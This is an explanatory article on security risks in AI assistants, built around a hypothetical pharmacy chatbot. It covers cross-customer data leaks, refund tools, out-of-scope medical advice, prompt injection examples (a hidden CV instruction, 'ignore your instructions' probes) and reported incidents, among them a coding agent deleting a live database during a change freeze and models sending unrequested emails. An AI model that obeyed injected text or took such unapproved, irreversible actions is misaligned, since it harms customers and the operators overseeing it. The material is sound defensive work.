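# Security risks in applications built on generative AI: leaked personal data, misused tools and out-of-scope advice

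## How these applications are built and where they fail

A generative AI application is a program that uses a large general-purpose AI model to answer questions or carry out tasks, such as a bank's support chatbot or an assistant that searches a company's files. Most companies that offer such an application rent or download the model rather than train it themselves, then write software that connects it to their own documents, databases and business systems. These connections make the application useful but also create ways to fail that the model alone does not have. Personal data can reach the wrong person. An application that can act, for instance by paying refunds, can take a harmful action. A customer chatbot can give answers or advice the company never meant it to give.

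### What the model does and what the developer adds

The large model at the centre is a *foundation model*, which its developer trained on very large amounts of general data so that others can build many different applications on it. The foundation models in customer assistants are mostly large language models (LLMs), which receive text and return text. Software cuts the incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes how probable each possible next token is, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats this until the reply is complete. The model itself does not open files or look up orders.

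The *application layer* is everything the developer puts around the model. Much of its work is to prepare the *context*, which is all the text the model receives when it produces a reply.

The context usually begins with the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions in ordinary language. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) compares the system prompt to the core program logic of traditional software, with the model as the engine that executes it. As the comparison suggests, much depends on these instructions, but they are less reliable than code, which a processor carries out every time. A sentence in a system prompt only makes some replies more likely than others.

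Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or *retrieval* for short, gives the model material that it never learned in training. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows this material from the original sources through indexing, search and context assembly to the response. Indexing cuts documents into chunks and turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The search then finds the chunks closest to the question. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for its public website, works this way. Its team also re-ranks the results by document type to bring up more current and relevant pages (*Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

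A *tool call* lets the application act on the model's output. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the sequence. The application sends the model a prompt and descriptions of some functions, and the model can return a structured request to run one of them. The application's own code, not the model, runs the function and sends back the result. The model then writes an answer or requests another call. In Aalto University's course material *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation*, the application inspects and validates each request before running anything, so the developer can have it reject some requests. An *agent* is an application in which the model chooses and makes a series of these calls to reach a goal.

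A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so something outside the model must also supply the earlier conversation each time. Oracle's *Function Tools in OCI Generative AI* describes two ways to do this. The model provider's service can track the conversation, or the application can resend the whole history with every call.

Finally, there are *guardrails*, separate checks that block or change the model's inputs or outputs. In GOV.UK Chat, one guardrail checks the user's question for attempts to talk the model out of its restrictions, and another checks the draft answer for unwanted content such as personal data. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, each check is an additional call to a language model. The team decided on the output check after people deliberately made the system fail in ways that, according to *Output guardrails* (2024), the team did not believe better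 prompt wording could fix.

Developers added these parts over several years. *Securing the Agent* (2026) traces how applications developed from services that only took in and returned text to ones that added retrieval, then tools, then agents that run many steps with little supervision. It argues that each phase inherited the security gaps of earlier phases.

### One message through an online pharmacy

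A hypothetical online pharmacy has a customer assistant that reads help pages and customer records, looks up orders, changes delivery addresses and issues refunds. The pharmacy deployed it only for those jobs, and questions about medicines are supposed to go to a pharmacist. A customer called Anna logs in and types, "Where is my order, and can I take it with ibuprofen?"

1. The pharmacy's server receives the message together with Anna's login session, which tells ordinary code her account number. An input guardrail checks the message and lets it pass.
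2. Retrieval code searches the help pages and the customer records. It returns a page on delivery times, a page on how to reach the pharmacist, and Anna's record.
3. The application assembles the context from the system prompt, the tool descriptions, any earlier messages, the two help pages, Anna's record and her new question.
4. The model returns a tool call. It requests the order look-up, with an order number that it has copied from Anna's record.
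5. The application's code checks the form of the request and queries the order database. Back come the delivery status, a note from the courier, Anna's address and the name of her tablets.
6. The application calls the model again with everything from before plus this result. The model returns a draft reply: the parcel left the warehouse yesterday, and the pharmacist can answer the question about ibuprofen.
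7. An output guardrail checks the draft. The website shows it to Anna, and the application stores the exchange so that it can supply it again with her next message.

Answering Anna's short question took four model calls, two of them for guardrails, and several pieces of ordinary code. It also moved more personal data than she would probably guess. The delivery status alone would have answered the first half of her question, but the order look-up also returns the name of the medicine, so health information is now in the context and the stored conversation. GOV.UK Chat avoids much of this problem by filtering out pages likely to contain personal data before they reach the search database, as the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* explains. The pharmacy cannot fully copy this approach because its assistant needs customer records.

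### Where the path breaks

Another customer's record can enter at step 2. The search ranks texts by closeness of meaning, regardless of who may read them. If it covers all customers, the record of a different Anna with a similar order may rank first. The retrieval code often connects to the database through a *service account*, a login for a program rather than a person. If that account can read every row, the database will return any row the code requests. The model's context then contains the other customer's address, with nothing to mark it as someone else's.

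Sage Copilot, an assistant from the British accounting software maker Sage, also showed customers' information to other users, and Sage briefly suspended it in January 2025, according to Vumetric's *Sage Copilot grounded briefly to fix AI misbehavior* (2025), which summarises a report by The Register. Sage called the issue minor.

A refund can go to the wrong account at steps 4 and 5. Suppose Anna writes back that the parcel never came and that she wants her money back. The model returns a refund request containing an account number. If that number came from the wrong record, the request is still well formed, and code that checks only the form will issue the refund. OpenAI's guide advises developers not to have the model fill in values that the application already knows. In its example, a refund function takes no order number from the model because the application's code supplies it. The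 guide presents this as a way to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security because the model can't pass a wrong order number to the function.

The model can give dosing advice without retrieving a wrong record or using a tool. At step 6 it could return a confident paragraph about ibuprofen, because its training data contained plenty of text on the subject. *GOV.UK Chat*, a record published by the responsible ministry, DSIT, describes a system designed to answer only from government pages, in which the developers ask the model to ignore its training data. A prompt can request this but cannot enforce it. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that a few answers in an early trial presented incorrect information as fact, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions, and that some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name.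 Customers may well trust a pharmacy in a similar way. Even correct dosing advice would be a failure for the pharmacy, because the company had reserved the question for a pharmacist.

### Why the model cannot enforce access rules

The easiest remedy would be a line in the system prompt telling the model to show a record only to the customer it belongs to. That line is worth having, but it can't replace access control.

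The US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes many of the security problems in these applications to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. The system prompt, Anna's question, the help pages and the courier's note all arrive as a single stream of tokens. Developers label the parts of the stream, and model makers train their models to give some labels more authority than others, but the labels have proved to be weak safeguards.

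Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weakly labels such as "user", "tool output" or the model's own reasoning affect what a language model takes a piece of text to be. They trained small classifiers to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which label surrounded a text. The training texts were identical under every label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label itself. The researchers then ran one harmless conversation about gardening through a fairly small model. The passages of reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with correct labels, 83% without any labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text. The score depended on the wording, and the labels made almost no difference. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secret data,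 the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

The server identifies Anna by her login, but the model receives only text. The sentence "I am ordering for my mother" looks the same whether it is true or false. The application could add Anna's account number to the context, but the model would receive that as text too, alongside everything else.

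The output is also probabilistic, so the same context can produce different replies. Even if the line in the system prompt works in 999 out of 1,000 conversations, a pharmacy with 10,000 conversations a day would break its own rule about ten times a day. By contrast, if ordinary code restricts a database query to Anna's account number, the query returns only her rows, however the question is worded.

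### Prompt injection, and accidents that look like it

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow someone else's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term to 2022. He attributes the flaw to developers' habit of joining their own instructions to untrusted content in one prompt, then treating the reply as if a firm boundary had separated the two. A user can type the text directly. The injection is *indirect* when the text arrives through a document, an email or a tool result. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it. In the pharmacy, the courier's note at step 5 could carry an injection, and Anna would never see the note.

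NIST likens prompt injection to SQL injection, an old weakness in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. David C agrees that the two are similar but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because SQL injection can be fully fixed. Developers can specify exactly which part of a database query is the command. A language model has no equivalent setting because it only predicts the next token, and David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed. He advises putting the limits in ordinary code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners rank prompt injection as the leading risk in these applications, despite relatively few recorded incidents.

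*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) disputes the usual description of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data. It gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The added sentence contains no instruction, only a claim, and what matters is whether that claim is true. An agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore real approvals.

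Their experiments also help to separate attacks from accidents. In an attack somebody supplies text in order to get the wrong result, and in an accident nobody does. The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One version falsely claimed some authority for the assistant to act, and the other made no such claim. The user had asked only for a summary, so the right number of replies was zero. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, sent an email anyway in 54.0% of cases with the false claim and in 49.8% without it. The deception added about four percentage points to a failure that was already there. (Some of the neutral emails did mention that an automated reply would be fine, so they offered a little encouragement.)

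A version of the same model that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection sent an email in 85.1% of the neutral cases, but it sent none when tested on a separate set of 4,300 emails containing injections written by people. Both models are old, and the percentages will not carry over to current ones. But resisting attackers and staying within the limits of a task should still be different properties, and a good score on one is poor evidence of the other. For the pharmacy, a filter that looks for suspicious text would not catch the other Anna's record, which contains none. A restricted query deals with the wrong record whether an attacker or a bad search result caused the error.

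### Flaws of the model and flaws of the application

A developer who finds a failure needs to know who can repair it. The flaw may be in what the developer built around the model, or in the model itself, in which case every application that uses the model has it. Role confusion, as Ye and colleagues measured it, is a flaw in the model, so the pharmacy cannot patch it and can only limit the damage.

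The chatbot of the train operator Eurostar is an example of the other kind. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* reports that the customer's browser sent the entire conversation to the server with each new message, but the server checked only the newest one. Altered text in earlier messages could therefore get past the guardrail. Hackaday's *Great Trains, Not So Great AI Chatbot Security* (2026) identifies the same weakness. A better model would not have helped. The fix is ordinary engineering, such as keeping the history on the server, where the customer cannot edit it. The flaws were fixed before the security firm published them.

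How serious this was is open to dispute. In an analysis of the case, mldangelo objects that the security firm, Pen Test Partners, demonstrated no access to other people's data and no unauthorised action, and that several of its findings rest on what could happen if the chatbot had more capabilities. This is a fair point about severity, which depends heavily on what an application can reach. The same gap could do more harm in the pharmacy's assistant, which has access to customer records and a refund tool.

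Published vulnerability reports suggest that familiar programming mistakes cause many of the security problems in these applications. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories that mention language-model components. They found no new class of coding weakness. Most advisories described long-known errors, such as code that runs untrusted input as a command. When they classified a sample of 100 by the role the weakness played in the system, 20% involved a model with too much autonomy or too many permissions, 18% involved prompt injection, and 37% fell into more than one category. Because these advisories record defects in published open-source packages, they are poor evidence of how often a company sets permissions badly or a chatbot gives out-of-scope medical advice. Shifat and colleagues conclude that the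 advisories underrepresent risks that arise through the model.

Many failures require flaws in both the model's behavior and the developer's code. A misleading note can cause the model to request a refund to the wrong account, but money moves only if the developer's code accepts whatever account the model names. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reflects this overlap by counting SQL injection as a language-model problem once a model writes the database query or untrusted database content enters the prompt.

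The application layer also includes software that the developer rents. *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (Axios, July 2026) describes a critical flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building customer service bots. According to Varonis, the security company that discovered the flaw, an attacker who controlled one bot could secretly read its conversations with customers and send them messages in its name. In some cases, the attacker could also tamper with the company's other bots in the same Google Cloud project. Google had to patch the flaw itself, because careful code on the pharmacy's side would not have fixed it.

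## Listing what the assistant can read, do and say

Before choosing safeguards, a developer needs to know what the assistant could get wrong and how bad each mistake would be. A simple way to find out is an inventory with a row for each data source the assistant reads, each tool it can call and each kind of statement it makes to customers. For each row, the developer records whose authority the assistant uses, who can write to the source, the worst outcome and whether anyone can reverse it.

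### Filling in the columns

A tool's authority may come from the customer's own login or from a service account that can read everyone's data. Citadelo, a security firm, advises running tools with the rights of the person asking, so the agent can never do more than that person could. The assistant's statements also carry authority, because customers will read them as coming from the company.

The column for writers matters because anyone who can add text to a source can add instructions for the model. Citadelo recommends mapping every place where untrusted content reaches the model, such as uploaded files and emails, and working out the worst that could happen if that content contained malicious instructions. Honest writers also belong in the column, because an employee who forgets to update a help page can cause wrong answers.

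Nobody writes text into a tool, so for tools this column lists everyone whose text can influence the request. This is often more people than the developer expects, because the model composes a tool call from the entire context. Anyone who can write to one source in the context can therefore influence every tool available in that conversation. For example, a courier with no login to the pharmacy's refund system still belongs in the refund row, because the courier's note is in the context when the model writes a refund request.

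To identify the worst outcome, the developer should assume that the model has already failed and ask what happens next. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of security risks for developers, also starts from outcomes. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese developer site, describes a diagram from OWASP's latest list. The diagram has entry points on the outside, risks that amplify an attack in the middle, and final impacts at the centre. Attacks move inward, while defenders start from the impacts they most need to prevent and work outward.

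The last column helps identify which actions a person should approve before the assistant takes them. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, recommends human approval for anything hard to reverse, as Constantin reported in *The hardest AI security problems...* (2026). Wilson also prefers read-only tools to general connectors, and using them would remove the worst outcomes from some rows.

### The pharmacy's inventory

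This is how the table might look for the pharmacy's assistant before anyone has added safeguards.

| Rank | Row | Whose authority | Who can write to it or influence it | Worst outcome | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statements about medicines | The pharmacy's name | The customer; whoever wrote the model's training data | A customer takes a dangerous dose or combination | No |
| 2 | Tool: change delivery address | Service account | Anyone with text in the context | A stranger receives the medicine and the patient goes without | Only until the parcel leaves |
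| 3 | Customer records | Service account that reads every record | Customers, staff | A stranger learns a patient's address and health information | No |
| 4 | Tool: look up an order | Service account | Anyone with text in the context; couriers write notes in the result | The same disclosure, for one order | No |
| 5 | Stored conversations | Service account | The customer; everyone whose text an earlier look-up returned | One customer's conversation appears in another's | No |
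| 6 | Tool: issue a refund | Service account | Anyone with text in the context | Money goes to the wrong account | Sometimes |
| 7 | Statements about orders and refunds | The pharmacy's name | Customers, staff, couriers | The pharmacy promises something it does not offer | Sometimes |
| 8 | Help pages | Public | Staff | Many customers get the same outdated answer | Mostly |
| 9 | System prompt and tool descriptions | The pharmacy's developers | Developers | A customer extracts them and finds a password inside | Yes, by changing the password |

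The ranking puts injury first, then disclosure of health information, then money. Within each group, irreversible items generally come first. Customer records rank above the order look-up because the record search covers every customer and a near match can bring up the wrong person, while the look-up needs a specific order number. Another pharmacy could reasonably choose a different ranking, especially in the middle of the table.

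A review that lists only permissions would miss the top row, which involves no database and no tool.

The details of a tool can change its rank. A refund tool that can send money to any account the model specifies is far more dangerous than one that can only refund the card used for the order, even if both are named "refund" in the code. The inventory should record which one the pharmacy has.

The system prompt belongs in the bottom row only if it contains nothing secret. It should rank higher if the pharmacy keeps a database password there or relies on a hidden instruction to control access. OWASP's 2026 list tells developers to assume that users can discover hidden context, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account by the security vendor Invicti that quotes the list at length.

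### The OWASP list for 2026

A ranking by worst outcome doesn't show how often each failure happens. For frequency, developers often turn to the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. Its third version, published in August 2026, is the first to use incident data, and OWASP (2026) says it drew on hundreds of experts and thousands of real incidents. The third column below gives each entry's place in the 2025 edition.

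| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | An example in the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A courier's note makes the model request a refund |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Anna receives another customer's address |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The refund tool can pay any account |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | The downloaded model or a software package contains malicious code |
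| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone plants false text in the help pages |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Someone runs up an enormous bill for model calls |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant states a wrong dose with confidence |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as "system prompt leakage" | A customer extracts the tool descriptions |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The search ignores who may read a record |
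| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The website runs code that the model wrote into a reply |

ReversingLabs, another security vendor, describes how the project arrived at this order. The project leaders collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automatic classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. Practitioners' votes counted for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter, because the leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the collective judgment of people who defend these systems. The incidents can still move an entry when they differ widely from the votes.

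Votes closely matched incidents on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Excessive agency rose further than any other entry except unbounded consumption. OWASP traces it to tools that do more than the job needs, overly broad permissions, and too much freedom to act without approval. The inventory records the first two directly.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with the emphasis on limiting agents. He told ReversingLabs that an agent needs enough agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that fast feedback after a failure does more good than another approval step beforehand. His argument has some force for rows whose actions somebody can reverse. If the pharmacy notices a mistaken refund within minutes, it may get the money back. But feedback after a health record has been disclosed comes too late to help that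 patient.

### Why prompt injection is rare in the records

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk.

This may be right, but the counts cannot confirm it. The number of recorded incidents of any kind is roughly

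recorded incidents = uses × share that fail × share of failures noticed × share of those published

Good defences, poor detection and secrecy can each reduce the number of recorded incidents, and the total doesn't show which of them did. Suppose one kind of failure happens 1,000 times and 1% of cases become public, while another happens 50 times and 40% become public. The database will contain 10 cases of the first and 20 of the second.

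Prompt injection is probably under-recorded, whether or not the defences work. Users may see no sign of an indirect injection. A company that finds one in its own assistant has little to gain from announcing it, and vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in widely used software, not in private assistants like the pharmacy's. If an injected instruction causes a leak, a classifier that allows only one label per incident may record it as disclosure rather than injection. Many of the security advisories that Shifat and colleagues sorted fitted more than one category.

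If strong defences were enough to keep prompt injection out of the incident record, sensitive information disclosure should be rare there too, since companies also work hard to protect personal data. Yet disclosure ranks about as high in the record as it does in the vote. The comparison is rough, partly because privacy laws in many countries require companies to report breaches of personal data, while an injection that exposes no such data may not have to be reported. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If so, any effect of defences must come mainly from the software around the models.

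Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom among practitioners but near the top in the incident record, which Invicti calls the widest gap in the list. Reporting may again explain part of the gap, because a customer can see a wrong answer and send a screenshot to a newspaper. Still, the record is some reason for the pharmacy to keep medicine statements at the top of its table, even if security staff worry more about attackers.

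OWASP's main advice is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to make sure that nothing important breaks when someone fools it, so the pharmacy doesn't need to work out why the injection count is low.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller collection of 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates removed 115. Every record needed a source the team could retrieve and a verbatim quotation establishing the event, and they set aside 52 leads that lacked this support. One person assigned or settled the labels. A second checked all of them but could see the first person's labels, so the check does not measure how often two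 people would agree independently.

The registry separates harm that happened from harm that someone showed to be possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, which counts as realized harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data. The registry lists that case as demonstrated because no source documented harm to a customer. A separate label records how each event became public.

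| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researcher or vendor disclosed a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Realized harm occurred in 184 records, or 38%. This share mostly reflects which sources published, so it is not an estimate of the chance that an agent's failure hurts somebody. If there had been twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same proportion of harm among them, the share would have fallen to about 24% without any agent becoming safer. A single security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, but none of the 81 that involved harm.

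Comparisons inside the registry are unreliable for the same reason. Among those 336 records, the share with realized harm is 8% for simple assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems. This gap is weaker evidence against autonomy than it looks, because many of the assistant records are researchers' disclosures, while the autonomous group has far more real incidents. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue so that every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares were 42% and 45%.

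Reweighting cannot turn these counts into rates, because the registry has no denominator, such as the number of agents in use or tasks completed. It also cannot show which safeguards work, because companies seldom report attacks that a safeguard stopped, and for 390 of the 487 records the sources do not establish how any safeguard performed. The researchers searched in English and disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

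The table bears on OWASP's defense effect. Most of the 199 disclosed flaws were still open when researchers found them, yet only two came with documented harm. Not all of them involve prompt injection, but they show that a risk can have few recorded victims even where defences have gaps. The 87 harmful failures without an attacker matter just as much to the pharmacy. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every InjecAgent case contains an attacker's instruction. A developer who used only those tests would never check whether the assistant returns the wrong Anna's record by accident.

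### Using the lists to find missing rows

Incident collections and risk lists are more useful for finding gaps in an inventory than for ordering it. For agents, a second list to check is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025), published in December 2025 with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. The 2026 LLM list covers the model as one component of an application, while the agentic list covers it as an actor with tools and memory. The agentic list's ten entries are agent goal hijack, tool misuse and exploitation, identity and privilege abuse, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure inter-agent communication, cascading failures, human-agent trust exploitation, and rogue agents.

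A leak of personal data to the wrong person falls mainly under "sensitive information disclosure" in the LLM list. If the leak happened because the search ignored access rights, "vector and embedding weaknesses" also applies. The closest entry in the agentic list is "identity and privilege abuse", which applies only if the leak involves misused credentials or access rights.

A harmful refund belongs under excessive agency, and also under prompt injection if someone planted an instruction. On the agentic list, Kumar and colleagues limit tool misuse to cases where an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely but within its privileges. The pharmacy's accidental refund fits this definition well, since the service account had permission to pay. If an attacker's text redirected the agent, goal hijack also applies. Such overlap is normal, as the registry's records within the list's scope average 2.14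 agentic labels each.

OWASP's two lists cover out-of-scope advice least well. A wrong dose is misinformation, and if Anna acts on it, human-agent trust exploitation also applies. But a correct dose is out of scope too, and no entry on either list clearly covers a true answer that the assistant was not deployed to give. A team that works only from these lists could leave out the row for out-of-scope advice.

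The lists also contain risks that the pharmacy's table lacks. Eric sorted the 2026 entries by where the main defence belongs and found that six concern the path of a single request. Supply chain attacks and poisoning can corrupt a model, software package or data source long before any customer sends a message, and unbounded consumption can run up costs. The table has a row for the pharmacy's help pages, which covers part of the poisoning risk. It still needs a row for the cost of model calls and another for the rented model and chatbot platform. The Dialogflow flaw showed that a stranger might read customers' conversations on such a platform.

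## Giving each user only the documents they may see

Three rows of the pharmacy's inventory describe cases where a stranger learns about a patient's health. Older software prevents most leaks of this kind with access control. An assistant can do the same, but the developer has to rebuild the controls because retrieval does not preserve the existing ones.

### How retrieval loses the permissions

A file on a company's server normally has an access control list, which names the people and groups who may open it. The server checks this list whenever someone tries to open the file. A retrieval system reads the file in advance and stores its chunks, or passages, with their embeddings in a *vector database*. It doesn't copy the access control list unless somebody writes code to do so.

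The indexing program needs a service account that can read everything it indexes, and the search may use the same account. An employee who cannot open the salary file can then ask the assistant about salaries and get an answer drawn from that file.

*Securing the Agent* describes this as a gap between relevance and authorization. An ordinary search returns document *d* for question *q* when

relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ

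where θ is a cut-off. A safe search has a second condition, P(*u*, *d*) = permit, where P is the company's access policy and *u* is the user. Better ranking cannot supply the second condition, since the salary file is the most relevant answer to a question about salaries whoever asks it.

The vector database needs its own access rules, even if it stores embeddings without the original text. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), attackers can recover the approximate content of a passage from its embedding, or find out whether a particular document is in the index. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval, describes misconfigured access to vector databases as an overlooked risk.

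### Putting the permissions back

When a document enters the index, each of its passages should inherit the document's owner and access list, stored in fields that the database can search. If the developer also indexes a summary of several documents, only people who may read all of them should be able to retrieve it. A passage without an access list should stay hidden until somebody assigns one, so that the omission causes a missing answer rather than a leak.

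The server should then take the user's identity from the login session and look up that person's groups itself, and nothing in the conversation should be able to change the result. The customer number in a search, like the order number in a refund, should come from code, not the model. Search filters cannot verify that the person who logged in really is Anna, which is a separate problem.

Once the user's identity is established, the server adds it to the search as a condition, and the database returns only matching passages. Some products give each tenant (a customer organisation on a shared system) a separate namespace or partition. The PostgreSQL database can store embeddings through the pgvector extension, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that PostgreSQL's row-level security then applies to them unchanged. Row-level security makes the database attach the condition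 to every query, so documents stay protected even if a programmer forgets to add it somewhere. However, the application must connect through an account that the rules cover, because PostgreSQL exempts administrators and, by default, the owner of a table.

The pharmacy can make its task easier by handling help pages and customer records separately. Help pages are public, so all customers can share one index of them. Customer records do not need a search by meaning, because code can fetch Anna's few records by her account number.

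### Filtering before or after the ranking

A developer can also search every document and then remove the results the user is not allowed to see. If the code is correct, nothing leaks, but the search may no longer be useful.

Suppose 50 tenants of equal size share an index, so each owns 2% of the passages, and suppose relevance has nothing to do with ownership. The search fetches the 20 most relevant passages and then removes those of other tenants. On average this leaves

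20 × 0.02 = 0.4 passages.

If 2% of the passages belong to the user's tenant and the search fetches 20 before filtering, about 67% of searches (0.98²⁰) return nothing the user may see. To get five usable passages on average, the search would have to fetch 250, and even then it would return fewer than five about 44% of the time. If the database applies the filter first, all 20 results are usable, provided the tenant has that many passages.

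Relevance and ownership are seldom fully independent. A finance department mostly asks about finance, so its own documents tend to rank well, and late filtering leaves it with more results than the example suggests. The pharmacy's customers are likely to be left with very few, because their records all look alike and each customer owns far less than 2% of them.

*Securing the Agent* measured how much recall is lost when a database can filter only after the search. Recall here is the share of the five best permitted passages that the search returned. Although the search fetched five times as many passages as it needed, recall fell from 100% with 100 passages in the index to 10% with 1,000 and 0.2% with 50,000. No other tenant's data leaked at any size, so a team that tested only for leaks would have approved a system whose assistant kept finding nothing or, worse, answered from its training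 data.

Filtering first can slow the search. Large vector databases follow links between similar passages in a graph, which is much faster than comparing the question with every passage but can miss some of the best matches. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, analyse what happens when such a graph contains passages that the user may not read. They define an inflation factor, the number of passages in the index divided by the number the user may read, rounded up. In the example above the factor is 50, so the search must consider about 50 times as many candidates to find the same results.

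A separate index for each role avoids the waste, but it stores every shared passage several times. Han and colleagues propose a compromise that groups passages by exactly which roles may read them and duplicates some groups within a storage limit. Their comparison also supports simpler methods in two cases. Filtering after the search takes less computation when a user may read most of the collection, and comparing the question with every permitted passage is faster than using a graph when the permitted set is small. For cases in between, the developer should test the actual database product, because a database does not necessarily apply a query's filter before ranking the passages.

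### The multitenant experiment

*Securing the Agent* also tested how much data leaks without a filter. The researchers, from the software company Red Hat, created three artificial tenants called finance, engineering and legal. Each had 100 documents of about 512 tokens, with some deliberate overlap in topics. They compared four designs, which searched with or without a permission filter and ran the loop of model calls and searches either on the server or in the client, the program on the user's side.

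Each design received 300 authorised queries, in which users asked about their own tenant's documents, and 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents. It also received 90 prompt injection probes using four methods, including telling the model to ignore its instructions and posing as someone with more authority. The main measure was the *cross-tenant leakage rate*, the share of cross-tenant probes that returned at least one passage the user was not authorised to see.

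| Design | Cross-tenant leakage rate | Injection probes that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Client-side, no filter | 100% | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Server-side, no filter | At least 98% | 56 of 90 (62%) |
| Client-side, filter | 0% | 0 of 90 |
| Server-side, filter | 0% | 0 of 90 |

Without a filter, plain questions exposed other tenants' passages more often than injection probes did. The injection probes that succeeded did so because the normal relevance ranking retrieved those passages, so an attacker didn't need to trick the model. With the filter, other tenants' passages never reached the model, so the wording of the probe made no difference.

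The rates near 100% show that ranking gives no protection, but they do not estimate how often everyday use would cause a leak. The probes deliberately targeted other tenants' documents, which made up two thirds of the collection. In a separate benchmark with artificial embeddings that were very similar across tenants, 52% of unfiltered queries leaked. The measure also counts passages retrieved, not sentences shown to the user, which is sensible for a security test because the model may repeat anything in its context.

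The zeros are more likely to carry over to other systems, because the filter is a fixed rule that does not depend on how a model behaves. They hold only if the login identifies the right tenant, every document has the right owner, and the database applies the filter correctly. The experiment used a mock login, so it did not test the first condition. The researchers were also testing an open-source framework that they present as a solution, but a developer can easily repeat this kind of test on another system.

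The client-side design with a filter also leaked nothing, but only because the client had not been modified. A user who tampers with the client can make it skip the filtered search and call an unfiltered one, which brings back the 100% leakage. The Eurostar chatbot had a similar weakness because its server relied on a conversation history that the customer's browser supplied. In the experiment, moving the loop to the server added about three seconds per answer, and the filter, including the login check, added about 19 milliseconds.

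### Permissions that change

An index is a copy, so it can go out of date. If an employee leaves the personnel department on Monday morning and the index updates its permissions every night, the assistant will keep using personnel files to answer that employee's questions all day.

Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, blame inconsistency and leakage between tenants on the common practice of keeping embeddings in one database, permissions in another and recent results in a cache, with code that synchronises the three. They moved all three into a single PostgreSQL database, where one transaction can change a document and its permissions together. In their benchmark on 50,000 documents, this removed the period of inconsistency and all leakage between tenants. Searches limited to one tenant also took 74% less time.

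The single database closes the gap only for documents whose permissions the developer manages there. Most companies keep files in systems such as SharePoint, Microsoft's document platform, and permission changes made in those systems still have to reach the index. For sensitive sources, the developer can add a second check after the index filters the search. The server checks with the original system whether the user may still open the few documents found. This makes each answer slightly slower, but an outdated permission in the index can no longer release a document.

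When a customer closes an account, the pharmacy has to remove the passages and embeddings as well as the original record. In a shared graph, removing many passages can break the links that the search follows, and Han and colleagues warn that the owner may have to rebuild the whole index. With smaller, separate indexes, the owner would only have to rebuild the affected part.

### Caches and conversation memory

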